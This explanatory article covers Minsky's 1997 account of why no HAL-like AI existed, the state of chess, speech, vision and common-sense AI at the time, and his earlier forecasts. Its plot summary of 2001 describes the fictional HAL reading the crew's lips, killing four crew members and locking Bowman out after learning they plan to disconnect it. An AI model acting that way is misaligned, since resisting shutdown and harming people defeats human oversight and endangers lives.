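# Marvin Minsky's 1997 explanation of why HAL-level AI had not arrived

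## HAL, the film's adviser and the 1997 book

For a 1997 book, the computer scientist David G. Stork asked Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence (AI) research, why nobody had built anything like HAL, the thinking and talking computer of the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Minsky answered that AI researchers had moved on too early to narrow problems, such as chess and speech recognition, and had neglected commonsense reasoning and general intelligence.

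In AI, commonsense knowledge means the everyday facts and expectations that nearly everyone has and rarely states. Commonsense reasoning means using that knowledge to draw conclusions about ordinary situations. Stanford Magazine gives the example of a reader who learns that George Bush is in Washington and assumes that his foot is there too. Nobody writes that down, so a computer that works only from the text will miss it.

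Minsky (1927–2016) trained as a mathematician. He helped organise the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. According to NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1959. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 1969.

He also advised Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001*, and Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick and then the novel. In a memoir written after Minsky's death, Stork describes Kubrick asking countless questions about what computers might do 33 years later and, especially, what they might look like. By Minsky's account, Kubrick first wanted to play chess, but Minsky declined because he was a poor player. Kubrick told him almost nothing about the story. Kubrick's main example was whether computers would speak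 coherently by 2001, and Minsky expected them to have good voices but little understanding. Both accounts rest on Minsky's memory, decades after the event.

### What HAL does, and where it came from

HAL 9000 runs the spaceship Discovery on its way to Jupiter, with two astronauts awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, and three more in hibernation. It chats with the crew in ordinary English, gives an interview to the BBC and beats Poole at chess. It tells Bowman his sketches have improved and recognises a crew member in one of them. Later it reports a fault in some communications equipment, but the astronauts find nothing wrong with the part. They shut themselves in a pod to talk about disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips through the window. HAL then kills Poole and the three sleepers and locks Bowman out of the ship.

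HAL-level AI here means a machine capable of conversation, vision, planning, chess and general understanding. The standard is hard to meet because it requires all of these abilities. A program that only plays chess falls far short, even if it plays better than HAL. The definition leaves out feelings because the film does not settle whether HAL has any, and Bowman tells the BBC that nobody can truthfully say.

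In the film, HAL became operational in Urbana, Illinois, on January 12, 1992, but in the novel the year is 1997. *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (Dr. Dobb's, 2001) repeats the usual explanation that Kubrick wanted an older HAL so that its death would be more poignant, while Clarke thought it foolish to send a nine-year-old computer on an important mission. Stork chose the novel's date as the occasion for his book.

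The novel also explains how HAL came to exist. Vacuum tubes make the first electronic computers possible in the 1940s, and solid-state electronics follow in the 1960s. In the 1980s, Minsky and a colleague called Good discover how to generate neural networks automatically, so that artificial brains grow much as a human brain develops. Nobody can follow the details of the result. The grown machine still has to learn, and Dennett and Stork (2020), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, quote Clarke's line about the perfect English HAL picked up in the "fleeting weeks of his electronic childhood". Clarke invented this account, so it is not evidence of what Minsky himself expected.

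A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from data. Real ones existed by the 1980s and had some following in the software industry, but Dr. Dobb's reports that companies found them hard to use commercially and saw little return. Much of AI instead used the symbolic approach, which builds programs from explicit symbols and rules that people write. Its best-known commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules to one specialty, such as configuring computer orders. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, complained that such software was brittle, meaning that it failed on problems its builders had not foreseen. A genetic algorithm, another method that comes up later in the argument, improves a set of candidate solutions by repeatedly varying them and keeping the better ones.

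### The book

Stork was chief scientist at the Ricoh California Research Center and worked on pattern recognition, including computer lipreading, an interest he traced to seeing HAL do it. In most chapters of his book, *HAL's Legacy: 2001's Computer as Dream and Reality*, an expert assesses how far real machines have got with one of HAL's abilities or one piece of its engineering. The book has sixteen chapters, and the Minsky interview, "Scientist on the Set", is the second, on pages 15 to 32. Clarke wrote the foreword, and Publishers Weekly's *Dave, My Mind Is Going* (1996) reported that MIT Press had also launched an edition on the web.

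Hubbard (1997), in *Review of HAL's Legacy*, counted it a strength that the contributors were insiders who had spent much of their lives on the problems they described. They also had a stake in the work they described. Murray Campbell, who wrote on chess, had helped build IBM's chess computer. Ray Kurzweil wrote on speech recognition and sold speech recognition software. Douglas Lenat, who wrote the chapter on common sense, had founded Cyc, a project to enter commonsense knowledge into a computer by hand. Stork, the editor, covered lipreading himself. Garfinkel (1997), a journalist, went over much of the same ground in *Happy Birthday, HAL*, a *Wired* article, and gave his own verdicts. His article is only a partial check on the book because he interviewed several of the same people.

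### The scorecard for 1997

In the opening chapter of *HAL's Legacy* (1997), Stork reports the view of David Kuck, a supercomputer designer, that engineers could soon build a computer of HAL's size and power. Kurzweil disagreed. He thought computers lacked the speed and memory for a HAL in 1997 and still would in 2001.

Chess came closest to a clear success. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue played six games against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It won the first, becoming the first machine to beat a reigning champion in a regulation game, but lost the match. Campbell explains that the program gives each position a number, high if it favours White and low if it favours Black, and looks ahead assuming that each side will always choose its best move. But the number of positions grows quickly. White has twenty possible first moves and Black twenty replies, which makes 400 positions, and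 after five moves there are trillions. A shortcut called alpha-beta reduces the trillions to millions without changing the answer, and special chips allowed Deep Blue to examine close to 100 million positions a second during the match.

On Campbell's reading, HAL sets a trap suited to Poole's level of skill, whereas Deep Blue would have played the best move it could find. Kubrick took the moves from a game between two people in Hamburg in 1913, so, as Campbell admits, HAL's play was almost bound to look human. Deep Blue also missed things that an amateur would see. In the last game of the match it was a pawn ahead but had let its own pieces become hopelessly trapped. After the match Kasparov showed the IBM team a position in which he was certain that Black would eventually give checkmate, and several minutes of search did not find it. Campbell did not count Deep Blue's kind of play as a sign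 of intelligence, and he thought a computer with HAL's capabilities was decades away. Deep Blue won a rematch in May 1997, after the book had appeared, which settled the question of its strength but did not affect Campbell's judgement about intelligence.

Kurzweil tested his company's speech recognition program on dialogue from the film. The program could handle a vocabulary of up to 60,000 words if the speaker paused between words or short phrases. Kurzweil played it four of Bowman's replies from the sketch scene: "Oh, not too bad", "Sure" twice, and "No, not at all". It recognised all four from a choice of 40,000 words and phrases, without previous exposure to Bowman's voice. It also recognised "HAL" five times in a row in the scene where Bowman calls the name more and more plaintively. Kurzweil concluded that speech recognition had already caught up with HAL, except for the need to pause.

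Nine short utterances are weak evidence for that, especially as he had trained the program beforehand on the two longer phrases. The pauses matter too, because people do not talk that way. Kurzweil's laboratory had a system for continuous speech, but its vocabulary was about a thousand words. Research systems that did better needed powerful workstations and still ran slower than a person talks. Garfinkel asked to see continuous recognition at Kurzweil's company and at its rival Dragon Systems, but neither would demonstrate it to a reporter. He still judged the problem largely solved and expected machines to reach HAL's level by 2001. Kurzweil knew that recognising words falls well short of understanding them. His company's medical dictation system could follow a spoken order to underline a sentence, but he expected it to answer "Command not understood" if asked to open the pod bay doors.

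Producing natural speech turned out to be harder than it looks. Joseph Olive of Bell Labs reviewed text-to-speech programs, which could handle single words and short phrases but lost the stress and intonation that people supply without thinking when they speak whole sentences. Hubbard thought the remaining hurdles were largely incremental. Stork was more pessimistic because he thought a convincing artificial speaker would have to understand what it was saying, and nobody knew how to build one that could.

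Lipreading was even further off. Stork's own systems combined sound with a picture of the speaker's mouth, which cut the errors of ordinary speech recognisers by 10 to 50 percent, according to Hubbard's summary. No system came close to lipreading without sound. Clarke thought HAL's lipreading scene was implausible, but Kubrick insisted on it. HAL's ability may be superhuman, since Stork told a local newspaper reporter, in Wurth's *HAL's abilities sometimes exceed computer reality*, that a professional lipreader had tried to read the scene and could not.

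In vision, computers could find edges, detect motion, track faces and recognise a handful of facial expressions. Garfinkel concluded that researchers could build a separate system for each thing HAL sees in the film, but no single system for all of them, and none that would cope with an unfamiliar setting. In one scene, HAL notices that Bowman has gone outside without his space helmet. Takeo Kanade, who directed the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, told Garfinkel he could probably write a program to spot one particular helmet if someone told him its colour, but not one that recognised helmets in general. Stork suspected that describing an arbitrary scene in words would be one of the last mental tasks computers would do well.

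Planning means breaking a goal into smaller goals, foreseeing obstacles and backing out of mistakes. Dave Wilkins, who wrote the book's chapter on planning, showed programs struggling with apparently simple problems in an idealised world of toy blocks. In Stork's summary, planning is hard, the systems of the time were not good at it, and HAL was not particularly good at it either.

Garfinkel discussed language and common sense last. Roger Schank of Northwestern University had built a program in the late 1970s called CYRUS, which read news reports about the American Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and answered questions about him. When asked whether Vance's wife had ever met the wife of the British prime minister, it replied that she had, at a party in Israel. By 1997 Schank was building systems that stored people's stories and played back the one that fitted a question, and Garfinkel compared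 using them to talking with a videodisc player. He found only one common-sense database in the world, Cyc. It interpreted "Fred saw the planes flying over Zurich" to mean that the planes were flying, but when "planes" was changed to "mountains", it interpreted the sentence to mean that Fred was flying. People had typed in all the knowledge Cyc used to make that distinction, and it could not yet learn by itself. Garfinkel estimated that machine understanding was another 10 to 30 years away.

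Stork concluded from these results that machines had matched or passed HAL on narrow, easily specified tasks but fell far short where the possibilities were practically limitless, as in language and common sense. Chess fits the first group well because it has fixed rules and a clear end. Minsky makes the same point in Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense* about one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in geometry. He says the job was easy because geometry rests on a few simple assumptions.

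Stork's list of examples for the pattern is less convincing. He counted speech, hardware, planning and chess as successes, although a few pages earlier he had called planning hard and natural-sounding speech unsolved. Most abilities seem to belong partly on each side. A machine could turn carefully spaced words into text, but telling "their" from "there" in free conversation takes some grasp of what the speaker means. It could find a particular helmet but not helmets in general. Stork expected speech recognition and lipreading to stay limited until computers had common sense and knowledge of the world, which he thought would occupy science for many decades.

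## Why Minsky and his fellow authors thought HAL had not arrived

Stork's contrast between narrow and open-ended tasks describes where machines fell short in 1997. Minsky blamed the shortfall on what researchers had chosen to study. In Stork's summary of the interview, good early progress had made researchers overconfident, so they soon turned to practical problems such as chess and speech recognition. They left undone the central work of finding the general principles of learning, reasoning and creativity that underlie intelligence. Minsky believed that without those principles the field would never achieve AI and would keep adding to what Hubbard quotes him as calling "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Hubbard adds that Minsky thought general AI would need better tools for representing knowledge on several levels.

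Learning, reasoning and creativity cover more than common sense, and Minsky did not always give the same list of what AI lacked. At a panel for HAL's birthday in January 1997, he said that common sense, short-term memory and emotions separate human from artificial intelligence, according to MIT News' *Scientists, fans mark HAL's birthday*. He also said that no computer could match an average four-year-old at putting things together.

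The diagnosis combines the claims that machines lacked common sense, that few people were working on it, and that more work would have brought HAL sooner. Hardly anyone in 1997 disputed the first claim, and a count of researchers and projects could test the second. The third is much harder to test because it concerns what would have happened if more people had worked on the problem, but a reader can accept the first two without it.

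### Why easy things are hard

In a 1982 essay, Minsky asked why programmers had got computers to do grown-up things before childish ones. His student James Slagle had written a program in 1961 that solved calculus problems about as well as a good university student, but two decades later no program came near a small child at ordinary talk and play. Minsky answered that expertise is simpler than it looks. An expert needs a lot of knowledge but only of a few kinds, whereas a child needs many kinds and has to manage them all together. People overlook this because, as he wrote a few years later, we are "least aware of what our minds do best".

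He had learned this partly from trying to build a robot. In the late 1960s, Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert tried to make a machine that could look at a structure of children's blocks and build a copy of it. Minsky's student Push Singh suggests in *Examining the Society of Mind* that this may have been the first time anyone faced how complicated ordinary thinking is.

To build a tower of blocks, a machine has to do several things that few adults would call thinking. It has to see where one block ends and the next begins, although a shadow can look like an edge. It has to work out an order for building, since the top block cannot go first. Then it has to find a spare block that isn't already holding something up.

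Two children playing with the same blocks have more to consider. Singh later proposed their game as a test problem for a machine with common sense and listed the kinds of questions it might raise. Some are physical, such as what would happen if one of them pulled out the bottom block. Others are social, such as whether to help the other child or knock the tower down. A child may also notice that the game has become boring. A chess program only has to choose its next move.

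Minsky's 1991 paper *Logical vs. Analogical* explained why programs that work in small, artificial worlds do not simply extend to larger ones. A rule that ignores context can seem quite general in a small world. As the programmer broadens that world, exceptions accumulate, and ignoring context, at first an advantage, becomes a serious limitation. For example, "A block stays where you put it" is a good rule for a table of wooden blocks, but it fails on a slope or when a two-year-old might move the block.

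Minsky did not think there was one best way to represent knowledge. His remedy, which he argued for in a 2000 article, was for a machine to hold the same knowledge in several forms, so that it could switch to another when one failed. A machine might store the tower both as a picture and as a list of which block rests on which. The picture is little help in deciding which block can safely come out, but the machine can work that out from the list. In *Part VI. Common Sense*, a draft book chapter, he wrote that a typical program gives up when it lacks some piece of knowledge, while a person finds another way to proceed, for example by analogy. So his complaint about common sense was that machines lacked both the everyday facts and the ordinary skills for using them.

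### Why researchers worked on other things

Overconfidence might explain why researchers left general problems in the 1960s, but not why they stayed away for decades. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, Horgan (2026) recounts spending a day in 1993 with Minsky, who described what he called the investment principle, which is that people who have become good at something tend to keep doing it and are slow to take up anything else. A research group with a productive method will therefore look for more problems that suit it.

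The history of computer chess fits Minsky's explanation. Campbell recalls that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed chess in 1950 as a way to study machine intelligence because its rules and goal are sharply defined. Programmers first tried to make machines play as people do and made little progress in years of work. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote a program that relied on brute-force search. From then on, each fivefold increase in computer speed added about 200 points to such a program's rating as it approached master level. Faster computers were coming anyway, so programmers had little reason to go back to studying how people think about chess.

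Stork's summary does not quite match the dates, though. Chess was one of the first problems researchers took up, as a route to general intelligence, not one they turned to after their early successes. In the 1970s, they gave up trying to make programs play the way people do.

Speech recognition is a better match. In 1971 the research agency of the US Defense Department began a five-year programme on it. By Kurzweil's account, the programme aimed for systems that would use every kind of knowledge, from sound to meaning, and would understand speech rather than just identify the words. Of the four main projects, only Harpy, at Carnegie Mellon University, reached the target of 90 percent of sentences correct with a vocabulary of a thousand words, partly by restricting the order in which words could come. In the 1980s the commercial field split between small vocabularies for telephone transactions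 and large ones for dictation. Companies were building on the narrow success of an ambitious project. Kurzweil presents this history as progress, so his account is more useful as evidence for Minsky's view than another complaint from Minsky would be.

Minsky later put more of the blame on money. In *2001 is Past, but where is Hal?* (2008), he wrote that a physicist can win a Nobel Prize for recognising what is wrong with a theory, while an AI researcher conceals limitations to keep investors. In interviews filmed in 2011, he complained that tremendous energy was going into barely significant applications, such as raising a shop's profit by 1 percent by telling it how many groceries to order. He recalled that the three main groups of the 1960s, at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, had 10 or 15 people each and were all very productive. By 2011, he said, it was almost impossible to get support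 for work that might take 40 years to produce results. He wanted some way to give promising students five or ten years to pursue long shots, because the most capable of them had little choice but to work for a law firm or a bank.

This explanation differs from overconfidence because a researcher who hides a program's limits from investors knows about those limits. Both explanations may be true, of different people or different decades, but frank criticism would help an overconfident field, whereas a field short of long-term funding needs new institutions.

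The narrow programs did not combine into anything broader. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, Minsky points out that no chess program could recognise text and no text recogniser could prove a theorem. He complained in *Machines Must Use Their Common Sense* (2001) that the builders of each expert system started from nothing. A medical student already knows that patients have families and dislike pain, but a medical expert system began without that knowledge, and its builders left nothing the next team could use for a program about, say, insurance.

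It is hard to tell from Minsky's remarks how few people worked on common sense. Minsky (2003), in a statement he had also given to a reporter, named Lenat as the only person working intensely on commonsense knowledge. When another interviewer asked who else was interested, he listed John McCarthy, Aaron Sloman, Lenat, Douglas Hofstadter and himself, and said they talked only to each other. He told Discover that three or four people were working on reasoning by analogy. The number depends on what he was counting, and each time he was speaking from memory about a field he wanted to change.

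Other researchers agreed that the field had moved away from human-level AI. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT's AI laboratory, told the Los Angeles Times, in *2001 Is Near, but ‘Hal’ Is Not* (1997), that people had backed off from the dream of a HAL and that nobody in polite society talked any more about building robots with human-level intelligence. Lenat complained to the same reporter that former colleagues had settled for "thin slivers". Brooks's account is stronger evidence than Lenat's because he rejected Minsky's remedy and had no reason to favor his view of the problem. Patrick Winston, who directed the MIT laboratory from 1972 to 1997, also thought the field had gone wrong, but he placed the mistake in the 1980s, according to Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?*. Minsky usually placed it earlier, as when he told an audience at Boston University that "AI has been brain-dead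 since the 1970s," in a speech excerpted in Kurzweil Library's *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003).

### His case against neural networks and genetic algorithms

Many researchers hoped to avoid the problem of common sense by building a machine that started with very little and learned the rest, as a baby does. Minsky called such machines "baby machines" and held that they had stalled, as had neural networks and genetic programs. He had built a learning machine himself as a graduate student in 1951. It was one of the first artificial neural networks and imitated the way a mouse learns a maze.

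One of Minsky's objections to neural networks was that the rest of the machine cannot use what a network has learned. The network's connection strengths serve one task, and other parts of the machine cannot read them, so those parts can neither use the knowledge nor determine why an answer was wrong. By contrast, a person who has learned to stack blocks can describe the method to someone else or try it on books.

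He also thought the usual networks were badly suited to problems that contain other problems. To build an arch, a child may have to stop to build a second pillar, then stop again to look for a block, while remembering each unfinished task. A network that passes signals straight from input to output has nowhere to store those tasks. In his 2008 notes, Minsky cited the denial of such limitations as an example of what researchers conceal.

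Minsky objected to genetic algorithms because they drop weak candidates without recording why those candidates did badly. People learn a great deal from knowing why something failed, and a method that discards the reasons is likely to repeat the same mistakes.

In the 1991 paper, Minsky criticised both the symbolic and neural-network schools for looking for a single unified theory, and he wanted machines that combined the two approaches. He told NOVA in 2010 that each practitioner was looking for "one magic way". His objections describe the small networks he had in mind well, but they do not show that a much larger network, with far more to learn from, would have the same limits.

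### What the other authors thought was missing

Whether more work on common sense would have brought HAL sooner depends on what else was missing, and *HAL's Legacy* contains conflicting views on that. Hubbard reports that Minsky forecast HAL's kind of intelligence in somewhere between 4 and 400 years. With a range that wide, Minsky could not say what another twenty years of research would have achieved.

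Kurzweil's answer, that computers were too weak, conflicts most directly with Minsky's. He estimated that the brain has a hundred billion nerve cells, each with a thousand connections, and that each connection makes about 200 calculations a second, for a total of twenty million billion calculations a second. Dedicated machines of the time could simulate about two billion a second, ten million times fewer. Kurzweil believed that the computing power available at a given price could double every nine months. Ten million is a little over 23 doublings, so at that rate the gap would take 17 or 18 years to close. He expected a computer to match the brain's raw speed by around 2020.

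If that is right, even many researchers working on common sense in the 1970s could not have produced HAL by 2001, because no computer could have run it. But this assumes that a machine needs about as much computation as a brain. A program built on the general principles Minsky wanted might need much less, though nobody knew how much less. Kurzweil agreed that speed alone would not produce intelligence and that the machine's organisation mattered even more. He proposed to get that organisation by scanning and copying a brain. Stork objected that even a successful copy would reveal little about how the brain learns or represents information, which is what Minsky thought researchers should be studying.

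Stephen Wolfram, the creator of the Mathematica software, agreed with Minsky that researchers had overlooked deep principles. He looked for them in complex systems, where simple parts following simple rules can produce very complicated behaviour, as water does when it swirls around a rock. Minsky would have doubted this approach, since he thought intelligence had no simple underlying rule. In the 1997 talk *HAL Isn’t Here?*, Wolfram treated HAL's absence as something of a historical accident. He expected the missing ideas to be basic, and thought the details of the brain would help about as much as the details of bird flight had helped the builders of the first aeroplanes. He said the most important thing was to believe that a thinking machine might be possible and to try to build one.

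Wolfram's own experience fits poorly with that view. *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (Wolfram, 1998) reprints part of his interview for Stork's book, in which he said he had been working on intelligent machines for about 20 years. He believed such machines were possible and had tried to build them, but he said a lack of practical and conceptual tools had held him back.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett stressed that a computer has to explore the world and learn from what happens. His example was Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks was building at MIT. Hubbard quotes a plan to give Cog an "embodied infancy and childhood", in which it would play with real objects and make friends. Dennett shared Minsky's interest in general intelligence and his dislike of settling for specialized systems. But Minsky regarded most robot-building as a distraction, while Brooks told the Los Angeles Times that the fatal error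 had been to build computer brains without bodies. In the Boston speech, Minsky called "stupid little robots" the worst fad of all and said graduate students were wasting three years of their lives soldering and repairing them. Both camps wanted a machine that knows what a child knows, but Minsky did not think it needed years of physical experience to learn it.

Lenat's view was the closest to Minsky's. He agreed that common sense was what AI lacked and that colleagues had abandoned it for safer work. He thought knowledge had to be entered by hand first, as Cyc's staff were doing, though the machine might later be able to learn more by reading and by talking to experts. If the problem was largely one of labour, as this implies, then Lenat's view gives the most support to the idea that more work would have brought HAL sooner. Minsky admired Cyc but thought a machine also needed many ways of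 using what it knew. They differed partly in emphasis, since Hubbard describes Cyc as dividing its knowledge into "microtheories", which he compares to the mental scripts that psychologists use to explain how people handle familiar situations.

Schank disagreed with the whole group about specialists. Hubbard reports that Schank asked whether anyone could then build a genuine computer that could hold the conversations HAL holds, and answered yes. He planned to build many local experts, each very good within its own setting. He considered this a reasonable way to build a HAL, at least for conversation on the subjects its builders had prepared.

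## What Minsky had predicted

Thirty years before his interview with Stork, Minsky was far more confident about when intelligent machines would arrive. Muehlhauser (2016) collected his statements in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to learn from past AI forecasts. Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many well-known predictions. He concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate it.

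### The forecasts of the 1960s

In 1961, when he was 33, Minsky said he was very optimistic that machines would eventually solve intellectual problems. He added, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," and he believed that Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, agreed. By saying "may", Minsky committed himself to little, and "our lifetime" is vague, though if he meant his own, it ended in 2016.

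At a panel discussion the same year, Minsky said he doubted that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it was still possible with a larger memory. He was also ready to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a human. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than a 704. Garfinkel later wrote that AI researchers in the 1960s thought they lacked only computers fast enough to run their methods. Minsky's remark suggests instead that a 704 might be nearly enough and that most of what was missing was the program, which was still his view in 1997.

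Minsky had put no date on these bets, and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who admitted he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait for them to prove correct and whether he would live that long.

In 1967 Minsky did name a period. He first noted that machines could already play games, learn to play them, handle non-numerical mathematics and deal with some ordinary language. He was "convinced" that within a generation few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He did not use "may" this time, and hedged only with "few" and "substantially".

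A generation is usually 25 to 30 years, so the deadline for Minsky's forecast fell between 1992 and 1997. By coincidence, HAL starts up in 1992 in the film and in 1997 in the novel. Stork was therefore asking Minsky about HAL's absence just as Minsky's own deadline passed. The forecast had failed, because machines in 1997 still lacked abilities such as open conversation and common sense, which make up too much of human thought to count as a few leftover compartments.

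In 1967 Minsky extrapolated from success with games and mathematics to nearly the whole of the intellect. He later explained the weakness in this reasoning himself, arguing by 1982 that such adult tasks are easier for machines than the things a small child does. Muehlhauser quotes a *Fortune* writer who, also in 1982, described a "first-step fallacy" in AI, the assumption that success with a simple system was the first step towards an intelligent one.

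### The quotation in *Life*

The most famous forecast attributed to Minsky comes from Brad Darrach's *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" to expect "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then start to educate itself, reach genius level within months and have incalculable powers a few months after that. Darrach added that he had checked this with other researchers, many of whom thought the timetable a little wishful and commonly asked for 15 years.

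The quotation still circulates. *This week in The History of AI*, a feature on the website AIWS.net, presents it as a bold claim that Minsky made and misnames the robot "Shakey the Dog". *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) cites the *Life* article as its example of a prediction that AI is just around the corner.

Minsky denied having said it. Two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, report that he protested when the article appeared and wrote a long rebuttal. In the 1997 interview he told Stork that the quotation was "made up". By then he had an obvious reason to disown it, but he had first denied it before the forecast could have failed. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal and ended his study by asking whether anyone still had one. Without the rebuttal, nobody can tell whether Minsky rejected the whole statement or only the dates.

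Other people in the article complained too. Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, told McCorduck that Darrach had spent a lot of time with the group and then described things he never saw. Darrach's article opens with a demonstration in which the robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks into one room after another, finds a block on a platform, and pushes a ramp into place so that it can drive up and knock the block off. Darrach reports getting gooseflesh. Raphael said that the laboratory was changing computers during the whole visit and never demonstrated anything, and that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

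Darrach's article also contains plain errors. It misspells the robot's name, Shakey, as "Shaky" and calls Alan Turing "Ronald." Darrach claimed that with the right equipment the robot could travel about the moon for months and lay planks across crevices, but Crevier commented that it could barely manage a straight corridor.

A misspelt name is weak evidence that a reporter invented a quotation. Raphael's complaint is much stronger evidence, because a reporter who made up an eyewitness scene might well make up a prediction. But Raphael had a grievance, and if the quotation was "out of context", Minsky may have said something similar as speculation, or with a condition that the reporter dropped. The short timescale also counts against the quotation, because three years earlier Minsky had allowed a generation, and Muehlhauser found no other forecast of his that was nearly as short.

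Another passage in the article is hard to reconcile with the prediction. Darrach reports that Minsky and Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year "crash attack" on learning, in which they would try to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told him it took a page of instructions to explain that Mary, who had a little lamb, was not eating it. Minsky later accused the field of neglecting this kind of commonsense problem. Someone just starting on such a problem would have had little reason to expect a machine that could read Shakespeare by 1978, though this evidence depends on the same unreliable reporter.

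### "Four to four hundred years"

In the 1997 interview, Minsky also described what he had really believed around 1970. He called this view realism and credited it to John McCarthy, who had said that if researchers worked really hard, they would have an intelligent system in four to four hundred years. Hubbard's review gives the same range as Minsky's forecast for HAL.

Muehlhauser looked for earlier versions of the remark and found none from Minsky before a 1981 article, in which Minsky quotes McCarthy, and none from McCarthy before 1977. That year McCarthy said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take five to 500 years. A year later he gave the same range for domestic robots. Both men may have thought this way in 1970, or they may have been optimists who became careful after the disappointments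 of the 1960s. The record fits both possibilities equally well. McCarthy certainly seems to have started as an optimist. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade.

The 1967 forecast that AI would be substantially solved within a generation is inconsistent with thinking it could take four centuries. Minsky could have changed his mind by 1970, but he would have had to go from near certainty to almost complete uncertainty in three years. He also gave a different account in 2010. When NOVA's interviewer suggested that the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956 had expected true AI within 10 or 15 years, Minsky corrected this to "maybe 30 or 40 years, within a human lifetime". That means 1986 to 1996, which agrees with what he said in 1961 and 1967. He was probably right to disown the *Life* quotation, but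 his account of what he had believed instead makes him sound more cautious than he was.

Turning each statement into dates shows how differently they can be graded:

| Statement | Dates it implies | Result by 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1961: machines "may" surpass people within our lifetime | By 2016, if the lifetime is Minsky's | Still open |
| 1967: AI substantially solved within a generation | 1992 to 1997 | Missed |
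| 1970: average human intelligence in three to eight years (disputed) | 1973 to 1978 | Missed by at least 19 years |
| "Four to four hundred years", counted from 1970 | 1974 to 2370 | Still open |

Only the 1967 forecast is both certainly Minsky's and definite enough to be proved wrong. The 1961 statement is only that something "may" happen, so almost nothing could refute it. The forecast of "four to four hundred years" would be wrong only if someone had built an intelligent machine before 1974 or if nobody builds one by 2370. It does exclude the view, held by some critics, that such machines are impossible, but it excludes so little else that Minsky deserves little credit for its not having failed.

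### What he told Kubrick

Minsky also remembered being more cautious when he advised Kubrick than he appears in the documents. In a 2011 Web of Stories interview, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he recalled expecting good voices but little understanding, and added that this had turned out to be true. People easily come to remember having expected what happened, so his recollection is open to some doubt.

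Stork described Minsky differently, as someone who in the 1960s expected rapid and broad progress in making computers speak, see, reason and have common sense. Stork's account of that period is not first-hand, because he got to know Minsky well only decades later. His dates are also unreliable, since he places their long conversations for *HAL's Legacy* around 1999, two years after the book came out.

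The one account from the time is by the physicist and writer Jeremy Bernstein, who visited Kubrick during the filming and profiled him in the *New Yorker* of 12 November 1966, which Scraps from the Loft reprints. Bernstein reports that Kubrick wanted to learn from Minsky whether any of the things he planned for his computers were likely by 2001, and "was pleased to find out that they were". Kubrick had corrected the proofs that spring, so he had at least a chance to object.

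This supports Stork's version and is some 45 years closer to the event than Minsky's, but it is second-hand and comes from a director who was hoping Minsky would say yes. The meaning of Minsky's answer also depends on what Kubrick asked. Bernstein says the film's computer talks, arranges the astronauts' meals, gives them medical treatment and plays chess. Minsky could have called all of that likely and still doubted that the machine would understand its own words. By his own account, he also knew little about HAL, since Kubrick kept the plot from him.

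Both memories may therefore be partly right, but Minsky's is again hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 1967, the year after the profile appeared. He predicted in print that few compartments of intellect would remain beyond machines by about 1997, which roughly describes HAL. A computer of 2001 that spoke nicely and understood little would have been a great disappointment to him.

### How he compared with his peers

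Minsky was not unusual among the optimists of the time. Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, which was 30 years too early. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found this famous line milder in context, because Simon went on to say that people would keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with others face to face. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would overtake people in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years, a range that includes all of Minsky's.

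Minsky could also have read sceptics. Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on AI research, which Muehlhauser judged largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser guessed, admittedly with hindsight, that if he had been around then, fewer than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to people like Simon and Minsky, might have left him optimistic about AI, while more than 40 would probably have led him to agree with Shannon. Garfinkel's view changed similarly in 1997 as he wrote his article on HAL. He started out thinking that real breakthroughs were 5 to 10 years away, and finished doubting that anyone would build a sentient machine for another 30.

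A survey gives a better idea of ordinary opinion than a few famous names. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered questions for a study that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, reported the next year. They gave these answers about when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human:

| Expected wait from 1972 | Dates | Share of answers |
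|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

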